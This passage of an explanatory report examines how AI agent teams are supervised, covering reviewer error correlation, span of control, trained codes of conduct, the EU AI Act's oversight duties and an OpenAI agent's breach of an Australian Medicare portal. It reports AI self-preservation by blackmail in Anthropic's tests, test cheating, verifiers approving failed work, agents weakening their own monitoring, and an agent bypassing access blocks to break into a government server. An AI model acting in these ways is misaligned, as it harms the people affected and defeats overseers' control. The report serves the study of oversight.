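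The two positions are closer than they sound. Xian and colleagues want principles that suit machines, and warn that agents lack human experience and don't keep to their assigned roles consistently. They also propose a sensible test, that a principle is worth adopting if it raises average performance across a set of tasks compared with an alternative. Liu could accept that test. They disagree mainly about how often familiar forms will pass it, and neither paper settles this, since Xian and colleagues ran no experiments and Liu's are mostly simulated. Other evidence is thin too. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 23% of 522 prominent AI benchmarks claim to include any organisational condition, such as information or authority split between several parties.

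### Central coordinators and independent agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested real agents in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools and total computing budget. The table shows the average results.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 |
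| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 |

The system joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them, and these teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent (63.0% against 53.4%). Teams with a coordinator to check the parts failed about as often as a single agent. On average, the coordinator made up for the harm of splitting the work, but these teams needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The debating agents also did about as well as a single agent, which is strong evidence against generalising from the near-total failure of the committee in Liu's simulation.

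Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' recorded text, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks.

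The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-like game, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make an item in three steps, while the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

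A coordinator can also spread its own mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through teams organised around a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones.

Teams seem to help most where a single agent does badly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. In *TeamBench*, teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where it scored highest. Part of this pattern may be luck, because some tasks are in the lowest fifth only because the single agent had a bad run, and almost any second attempt would do better on those. But if the 45% threshold is real, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

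Studies that control for cost also find little benefit from structure alone. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) added a planner and a critic to an agent that did simulated household tasks. Of 134 tasks, nine were solved only by the team and seven only by the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

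Even if a team does no better than a single agent on average, it might still relieve a person of checking if its reviewers catch the mistakes. One reviewer who misses 10% of errors lets through 100 in every 1,000. How much a second, equally good reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss the same ones. If each misses a share p, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = p² + r × p(1 − p)

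| Correlation | Errors missed by both, per 1,000 | Caught by the second reviewer, of the 100 the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.21 | 29 | 71 |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 0 |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same errors. In the latter case, the second reviewer adds expense and false confidence without catching any more errors.

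The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well models judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges built on small, freely available models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. These three models come from different companies, so using a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

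The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent models. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On 5.1% of items, all nine were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

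Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the official answers. If an official answer is wrong, every good judge will be marked wrong on that question, and this affects the correlation most for accurate judges, who make few other errors. The judges' task of choosing between two responses also differs from finding faults in an agent's work. Greater independence does not guarantee greater accuracy either. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own.

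*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on a task closer to real checking. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair still missed 65, more than the roughly 54 expected if the two models missed errors independently.

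GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song also acknowledges that the comparison uses one of the more favourable combinations of runs, and that software matched the findings to the planted errors without a manual check. Even in this favourable comparison, the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

Reviewers can also fail by approving work without checking it. *TeamBench* used software permissions to separate the jobs, so that no single agent could read the full requirements, do the work and approve it. When the verifying agents gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic check, they approved it 49.4% of the time. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim to have finished. The rate falls to 22.3% if we include the many cases in which the verifier gave no verdict. The verifiers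 were small models, so stronger ones may do better.

It isn't clear whether these verifiers helped. With one model in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, apparently because verifiers sometimes interfered with good work. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalysed runs with six models, found that removing the verifier lowered the share of tasks passed by 11 to 12 points. A verifier could lower the average score and still raise the pass rate, because only the average score gives credit for partly finished work.

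A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much the reviewer helps. If 95% of an agent's work is correct, a reviewer that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a reviewer accepts the mistakes of the specific agent it reviews. A company could have measured this for the AI shop manager, which ran on the same model as the agent it supervised, before putting it in charge.

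### One person in charge of many agents

None of these experiments varied how much a person supervised the team, so they can show whether a structure improves the work, but not whether it makes a supervisor's checking matter less, as a substitute would. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies two older ideas about human organisations to AI agents, and these suggest what to expect when one person has to oversee many agents.

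*Span of control* is the number of workers that one manager can manage effectively. For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues define it as the number that one person can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They don't expect one number to suit every case. The span should be smaller when the work is complex or mistakes have serious consequences, and larger when the work is routine.

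Suppose a supervisor has 400 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes to review a decision properly, which allows 40 reviews. If each agent makes 20 decisions a day and all of them need review, the supervisor can manage two agents. If reviewing agents check the decisions first and refer only one in 20 to the supervisor, the supervisor can manage 40 agents, but never sees 760 of their 800 daily decisions. If 1% of the 800 are seriously wrong and the reviewing agents miss a tenth of those, a serious mistake goes undetected on most days. The supervisor can manage more agents only because the reviewing agents do most of the checking, so safety depends on how reliably they catch mistakes.

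People can nominally supervise far more than they can supervise well. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots but their workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. In *TeamBench*'s 40 sessions with human participants, people who worked alongside agents often slipped into quick approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. It also suggests planting known errors in the queue to check whether the reviewer still notices them.

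*Authority gradient* is a term from aviation for a gap in authority, experience or ability that is large enough to impede communication. A junior pilot may notice the captain's mistake and say nothing, or the captain may give vague orders because what to do seems obvious. Tomašev and colleagues expect both problems with AI agents, because agents tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. If they are right, a bad instruction from one person directing many agents will meet little resistance, and that person may send it to every agent at once.

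Some evidence suggests that agents respond to rank. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that one small model deferred to its partner 76% of the time in an equal-status condition and 37% in a high-status one. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of agent team that wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. In one, a manager agent could order up to two revisions, and in the other it could only comment. The manager's authority increased how much text the models processed by 51.5% and slightly lowered the reports' usefulness ratings, from 4.72 to 4.62 out of 5. The first drafts were about equally good, but the finished reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The workers seem to have responded to criticism by becoming vaguer.

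The drop in quality was small, and the judges were the same five AI models that had written the reports. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority does help when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment doesn't really support this, because the teams did equally well on the laptops' specifications, the one thing that was easy to verify.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper authority gradient for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. This makes sense if it means agents need permission to act, but these are also the actions for which an agent's objection would be most valuable. A company can withhold the power to act and still give agents an easy way to object. In ImpossibleBench, giving OpenAI's models the option to stop and call for a person greatly reduced their cheating. But objections take up the supervisor's time. If each of the 40 agents in the earlier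 example raised one question a day that took 10 minutes to answer, the supervisor would have no time left to review anything else.

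## Codes of conduct trained into models

A person supervising 40 agents would have more time for reviews if the agents could settle most doubtful cases correctly on their own. Employers get some of this independent judgment by hiring people for their ability and professional orientation, two of the features on Kerr and Jermier's list. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, describes workers who meet their own high standards "without needing outside prompting".

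The evidence is stronger for ability than for professional orientation, which predicted nothing in Keller's research and development teams. One possible reason is that a professional code covers only a small part of a job. Medical ethics forbids a nurse to falsify a chart, but it doesn't determine which patient to see first this morning.

In 1980 the management researchers Charles Manz and Henry Sims described how people might work without a boss by managing themselves. A self-managing worker sets a goal, observes their own conduct and corrects it when it falls short. A salesperson who wants to make 20 calls a day might keep a tally, notice that they make few calls after lunch, and schedule more for the morning. Manz and Sims thought leaders could teach this skill, so a supervisor may have to do more at first before they can do less.

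An AI agent can go through the same steps, but observing itself only helps if it compares its work with the right standard. If an agent thinks the goal is to pass the tests, it will review its own cheating, see that the tests pass, and find nothing to correct. Developers therefore try to train the right standard into the model.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft standard for the models that Microsoft builds itself. It is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists red lines that neither users nor operators (the companies that deploy a model) can override. Models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. They must keep their reasoning visible and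 stay within the bounds their operators set, without expanding their goals on their own. Any agents they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict as their own.

The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task and tells models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's September 2026 article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Suppose an agent has to finish a sales report by noon but lacks permission to open the sales database, and it finds a colleague's password in a shared file. Under this rule, the agent should say it can't finish rather than use the password, even though the company then gets no report that day.

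The red lines resemble professional orientation because they hold whatever a manager wants. The rules about accepting shutdown and staying within set goals, however, make an agent more responsive to the people in charge. In the theory's terms, these rules are closer to enhancers than to substitutes, because they preserve a person's power to stop the work. Manz and Sims's worker set their own goals, whereas Microsoft wants people to keep setting the goals for AI agents.

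There is no evidence yet on whether the code works, because Microsoft hasn't used it in training. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. The faulty tests in ImpossibleBench could check whether models follow the rule about failing honestly. Stricter instructions did little to stop GPT-5 cheating on the benchmark's real projects, so Microsoft has some reason to try training instead of relying on prompts.

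### Teaching Claude to refuse blackmail

Anthropic trains its models on a code it calls Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, which is close to Kerr and Jermier's idea.

The best evidence on what such training achieves is a case where it failed. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in simulated companies. Its *Agentic misalignment* describes how Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one version, an agent with the goal of serving American interests reads in the company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

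In *Teaching Claude Why*, a more technical account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. They think that an agent in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue AIs. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This could matter in practice because companies often rename their agents, as Andon Labs did with Luna. Newer models may be less sensitive to the name.

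The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average over these three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
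| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though the dilemmas in the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons for the behaviour to the examples removed most of it. To produce these, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instructions before training. Some of the comparisons were repeated with 8,000 examples in each set and gave similar results, so the difference doesn't come from the number of examples.

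Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but the extra instructions also changed the content of the reasons. The best set of instructions told Claude to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules, and leave the final decision to humans. An agent that has learned to leave decisions to humans will probably not blackmail them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that lesson from the general benefit of explaining. The "reasoning" here also means the explanation Claude wrote for the reader, which may not be what drives its choices.

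The advice examples were the most efficient. In each, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advised them on what to do. Claude drafted the users' questions and its own answers, then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Much of the improvement therefore came from a written document, but it was used during training, so the agent didn't have to remember to consult it, as Luna had to with its attendance policy.

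In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before teaching it to hold conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that skipped the documents. The 65% rate is higher than the one in the table because this experiment counted only blackmail and used models with less safety training. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations covering the same material.

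Nobody supervised the agent in these tests, so they measure what the training achieves on its own. A full test of substitution would also vary the supervision, which these tests didn't do. But if an unsupervised agent misbehaves in 1% of runs after the training, even a perfect supervisor could lower the rate by only one percentage point, compared with 22 points before the training. In these scenarios, the training looks like a substitute for a person who would have stepped in.

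### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

A code of conduct is most useful in situations that nobody foresaw, so a model's good score on dilemmas like those in its training is weak evidence that the code will work there. The model trained on the advice examples passed a harder test, because those examples contain only conversations about somebody else's problem, while the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma and let it act. It also had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on far more examples that resembled the tests.

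Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the imitations. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differ in other ways too. Still, it suggests that a company should ask whether a developer trained its model on the test whose results it quotes.

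Later training could also weaken a code's effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small model with reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the constitution documents persisted, but the training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would use tasks that reward only results, such as passing a set of software tests. The researchers don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

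They also found a gap between knowing the code and accepting it. After the training, models gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A new employee can likewise recite the company's values without sharing them. However, it's unclear how well a model's description of its beliefs predicts how it will act.

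Recent Claude models also did well in the experiments with cheating teammates, though those were programming tasks that didn't involve blackmail. The experiments can't show how much of this good behaviour comes from the constitution, since Anthropic changed many other things between models.

The record outside such tests is less reassuring. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent built with a tool called OpenClaw that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This resembles the blackmail test, but it happened to a real person. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for misconduct in simulations with models from six developers, including its own. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted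 fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Because Anthropic was looking for such failures, the cases show that they still occur but not how often.

A code can also fail when an agent misjudges what its instructions allow. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

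### Rules that travel but are hard to verify

The main argument for trained rules is that they apply wherever the agent is working, at any hour, including in cases for which nobody wrote a procedure or set a permission limit. They also require no human attention at the time. For example, an agent that declines to use a colleague's password prevents the misuse without a reviewer having to catch it.

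The main argument against relying on trained-in codes of conduct is that an organisation that can read the code still can't readily verify that the agent will follow it. Even a perfect test score leaves room for rare failures. If an agent behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would allow up to about 300 failures in 100,000 similar situations. The calculation assumes that real situations resemble the trials, which is hardest to guarantee for cases nobody foresaw.

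Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 trained on imitations of the test, and later models may have trained on descriptions of it, because Anthropic published it in 2025. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before the test became public, so the experiments with that model avoid the second problem. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own, and they still recommend aggressive monitoring during training.

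Copies of one model add a further risk, because they share any flaw in its training. Suppose a certain kind of forged memo has a 1% chance of fooling each of 1,000 employees, independently of the others. If all of them receive one, it will fool about 10, and almost always between 2 and 20. Now suppose the memo has a 1% chance of fooling a particular model, and 1,000 copies of that model receive it. The expected number fooled is again 10, but the memo will fool either all of the copies or none.

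An organisation that could easily survive ten mistakes might not survive a thousand at once. It would also learn less from a trial period, because a thousand copies that have never encountered such a memo provide no more warning than one. Shared training does make the flaw easier to fix, since a developer who finds it can correct every copy at once, while an employer would have to retrain a thousand people. But the organisation using the agents usually can't fix the flaw itself, and when the developer supplies a new version, earlier test results may no longer apply.

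## Legal duties to keep a human overseer

The law requires some organisations to keep a person in charge of an AI system, however good the substitutes become. The clearest example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It covers only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

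Most of the agents discussed so far would fall outside Article 14, since Annex III doesn't list writing code or stocking a fridge. It does list recruitment, so the case is less clear for Mona, the agent that manages the Stockholm café and hired its baristas. A company that sold an agent to recruit staff would probably owe the full set of duties.

The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply to anyone yet. They were due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026 and to the Annex I products from August 2027, but the EU postponed both dates in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

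### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to software that ranks job applicants.

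| The overseer must be able to | Example | Supervisor's function |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Knows that it often misreads foreign diplomas | Checking |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Rereads some applications that it ranked low | Checking |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank | Checking |
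| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Interviews someone it rejected | Stopping |
| Interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, leaving it in a safe state | Halts the ranking before any rejection letters go out | Stopping |

This list doesn't include direction or motivation, the main concerns of substitutes-for-leadership theory, so the theory and the law cover almost entirely different parts of a supervisor's job.

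Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Of the overseer's three qualifications, authority matters most. A junior employee who can see that the ranking software is broken but needs three signatures to turn it off wouldn't qualify.

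Neither article sets a standard for how well the overseer must perform. Article 14 requires that the system enable a person to notice malfunctions, but it sets no minimum share that the person must catch.

### Could an AI reviewer be the overseer?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. A company that replaced its human overseer with an AI reviewer would therefore break the rule, even if the AI caught more errors.

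Automated checks can still carry out much of the oversight. Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and requires those measures to be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day about benefits, an AI reviewer flags 100 of them, and a trained official examines those 100 and can shut the system down. This arrangement could well comply, although no court has ruled on one like it. But the official would also have to understand what the AI reviewer tends to miss, because the other 9,900 decisions never reach a person.

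The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and an automated check cannot replace either of them. The requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because these authorities are among the most likely users.

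Article 14 also describes human oversight as a way to deal with risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and robustness, are met. So the Act requires a human overseer in addition to good engineering, which the theory would call a supplement. Nothing in the Act lets the deployer remove the overseer once the engineering is good enough.

### How good is the human overseer?

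The strictness of the law is harder to defend because people are often poor at oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and the advice they do override is often right. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help.

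Green's second objection is that such policies can cause harm even when the overseer doesn't. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and the public may then accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected. If the tool goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Green proposes placing the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

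Much of the evidence behind this argument comes from people who received a score or prediction, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and then made one decision. Supervising an agent is different. A programmer can run the agent's code to see whether it works, whereas a judge may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, or never find out. But a person supervising an agent may have to answer dozens of approval requests an hour.

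The available data on coding agents reflect poorly on human oversight. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to gu-log (2026), a technology blog that describes the manual approval setting as "security theater". The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports the same figure.

An approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the user rejects 70. The approval rate is 93% whether the user stops all 10 dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones, or picks the 70 at random and stops fewer than one dangerous request on average.

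Anthropic responded to the problem with "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to approve an action. Willison accepts that this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that auto mode would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. A person would have to stop the action in more than 89% of the same cases to do better. A tired user probably wouldn't, but a fresh one with only five requests to read that day might.

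Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A human or model approver who sees only the agent's next command may have no way to know that an attacker suggested it.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which found that experienced users approved less but interrupted more, also measured how long the agent works before it stops. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same months, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Most of the work people supervised therefore still came in short bursts that a person could follow. These figures are almost a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

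Programmers are also favourable subjects for such a study. They understand the work, they chose the tool, and they suffer if it breaks their code. An official assigned to watch a benefits system may have none of these advantages.

### The case for a named person who can stop the system

Green's evidence is mainly about checking, and a defender of human oversight can accept nearly all of it and still want a person with the power to stop the system. That person doesn't have to be the one who spots the problem. Suppose hiring software starts rejecting everyone who has taken parental leave. The overseer may miss this, but if a rejected applicant complains and a union takes up the complaint, someone has to be able to turn the software off that afternoon. A company with excellent automated tests but no such person could lose days working out who is allowed to decide.

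Testing before use, which Green recommends, also can't cover unforeseen situations or later changes to the model. And people the system affects need someone who can hear an appeal and reverse the result. Microsoft's draft code would have models accept shutdown by authorised people, but that only helps if an authorised person knows of a reason to shut the model down.

This reply supports a narrower duty than the one in Article 14, which also requires overseers to be able to monitor and interpret the system. It doesn't justify the assumption that a trained person will catch the errors. The two positions are fairly compatible, since an institution could test its overseer before relying on one. It might insert 50 bad decisions into a normal week's work and count how many the overseer reverses. If the overseer reverses 30, the true reversal rate is probably between 46% and 72%, and the institution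 knows that automated checks will have to catch much of the rest. It could also test the stop button and time how long the system takes to halt.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending with almost no human oversight, as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, it broke into a reporting portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

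The agent used a fairly simple method. It found that it could send instructions to the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks while doing this. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

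OpenAI told the Australian government nothing until September. The table, based on the tabled documents, divides up the delay.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency starting to deal with it | Almost 36 hours |
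| From then until the agency confirmed the vulnerability | About 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay. The government added some more, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

OpenAI conceded that it should have contacted the Australian government in mid-August, and said it had wanted to give a full account first (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated this explanation to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned to share even partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over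 rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

### Which of the supervisor's functions failed

Checking failed. For up to 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government server.

Automated checking was the only realistic way to find the breach, even with more human reviewers. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At one minute per run, one person would need about 1,900 years without a break to review a billion of them. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help search for such incidents. The failure was that the automated check came two months late. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. That may be true, but the claim is easier to make now that the company knows what to look for.

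The power to stop the agent was useless without that knowledge. The public record doesn't show whether anyone could have halted the run within minutes, because nobody had a reason to try.

The next failure was in accountability, and it was easier to avoid. From mid-August, people at OpenAI knew enough to send a warning, but they didn't send one for about a month. Sending it required no further automation, only someone with a duty to do it. OpenAI also applied its own threshold for disclosure, and decided that the agent's activity at the health statistics institute fell below it because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

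Whether direction failed is less clear. The assignment was harmless, but the published documents don't show whether the agent's instructions prohibited getting around access controls. The government's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident describe "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", which suggests that the agent went beyond what anyone intended. The agent didn't lack motivation, since it kept going after a refusal that would have stopped most human researchers.

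One of OpenAI's remedies needs no overseer. Its agents in these research environments can no longer reach the live internet and work from stored copies of web pages instead. A limit like this would have prevented the breach even if no person or monitor had noticed anything wrong.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have helped, even in Europe. It applies to high-risk systems while they are in use, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. This agent was still in training and evaluation, yet it could attack a real server.

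### When influence goes and responsibility stays

With AI agents, the danger of a neutralizer is that it removes the supervisor's influence but not the supervisor's responsibility. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the place where work happens from the place where responsibility, evidence and sign-off sit, and argues that agents can move the work without moving the rest. For example, an accounting firm can hand document extraction to an outside agent, but the firm still has to sign the audit. The paper is theoretical and uses illustrations instead of data.

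Hydari and Muzaffar also describe how an organisation can lose track of its own rules. Suppose an insurer's claims software sends claims above $10,000 to a manager. The insurer replaces the software with an agent, and the rule becomes a sentence in the agent's prompt. An employee who wants a shorter queue changes the figure to $50,000. The old software would have recorded the change and who approved it, but the prompt has no owner and no version history. Managers now see fewer claims than they think, and the insurer is still liable for all of them. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the accumulated cost of sorting out such rules.

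Speed can have the same effect on an overseer whom the company has properly appointed. Suppose one trained employee, with full authority and a working stop button, oversees software that screens 5,000 job applications a day. If the employee spends 400 minutes a day on this, each application gets 4.8 seconds. The company has followed Article 26 on paper, but the employee has little influence over the decisions and is the obvious person to blame for a bad one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Act's fines fall on providers and deployers, which gives the overseer some protection but doesn't stop an employer from firing them.

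After the breach, Australia's government agreed to consider a different kind of rule, a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the technology was dangerous.

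Such an offence would leave the company free to choose its safeguards. If automated monitoring catches more break-ins than people do, the company can rely on it, but remains responsible when the monitoring fails. Article 14 gives the company less freedom but guarantees that somebody can stop the system, which a penalty after the event does not. A reporting duty would address the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach and did not disclose it, but not the 54 days before that. Much also depends on what courts accept as "reasonable steps". If they accept a named employee with 4.8 seconds per decision, the offence will protect the public no better than the signature does.
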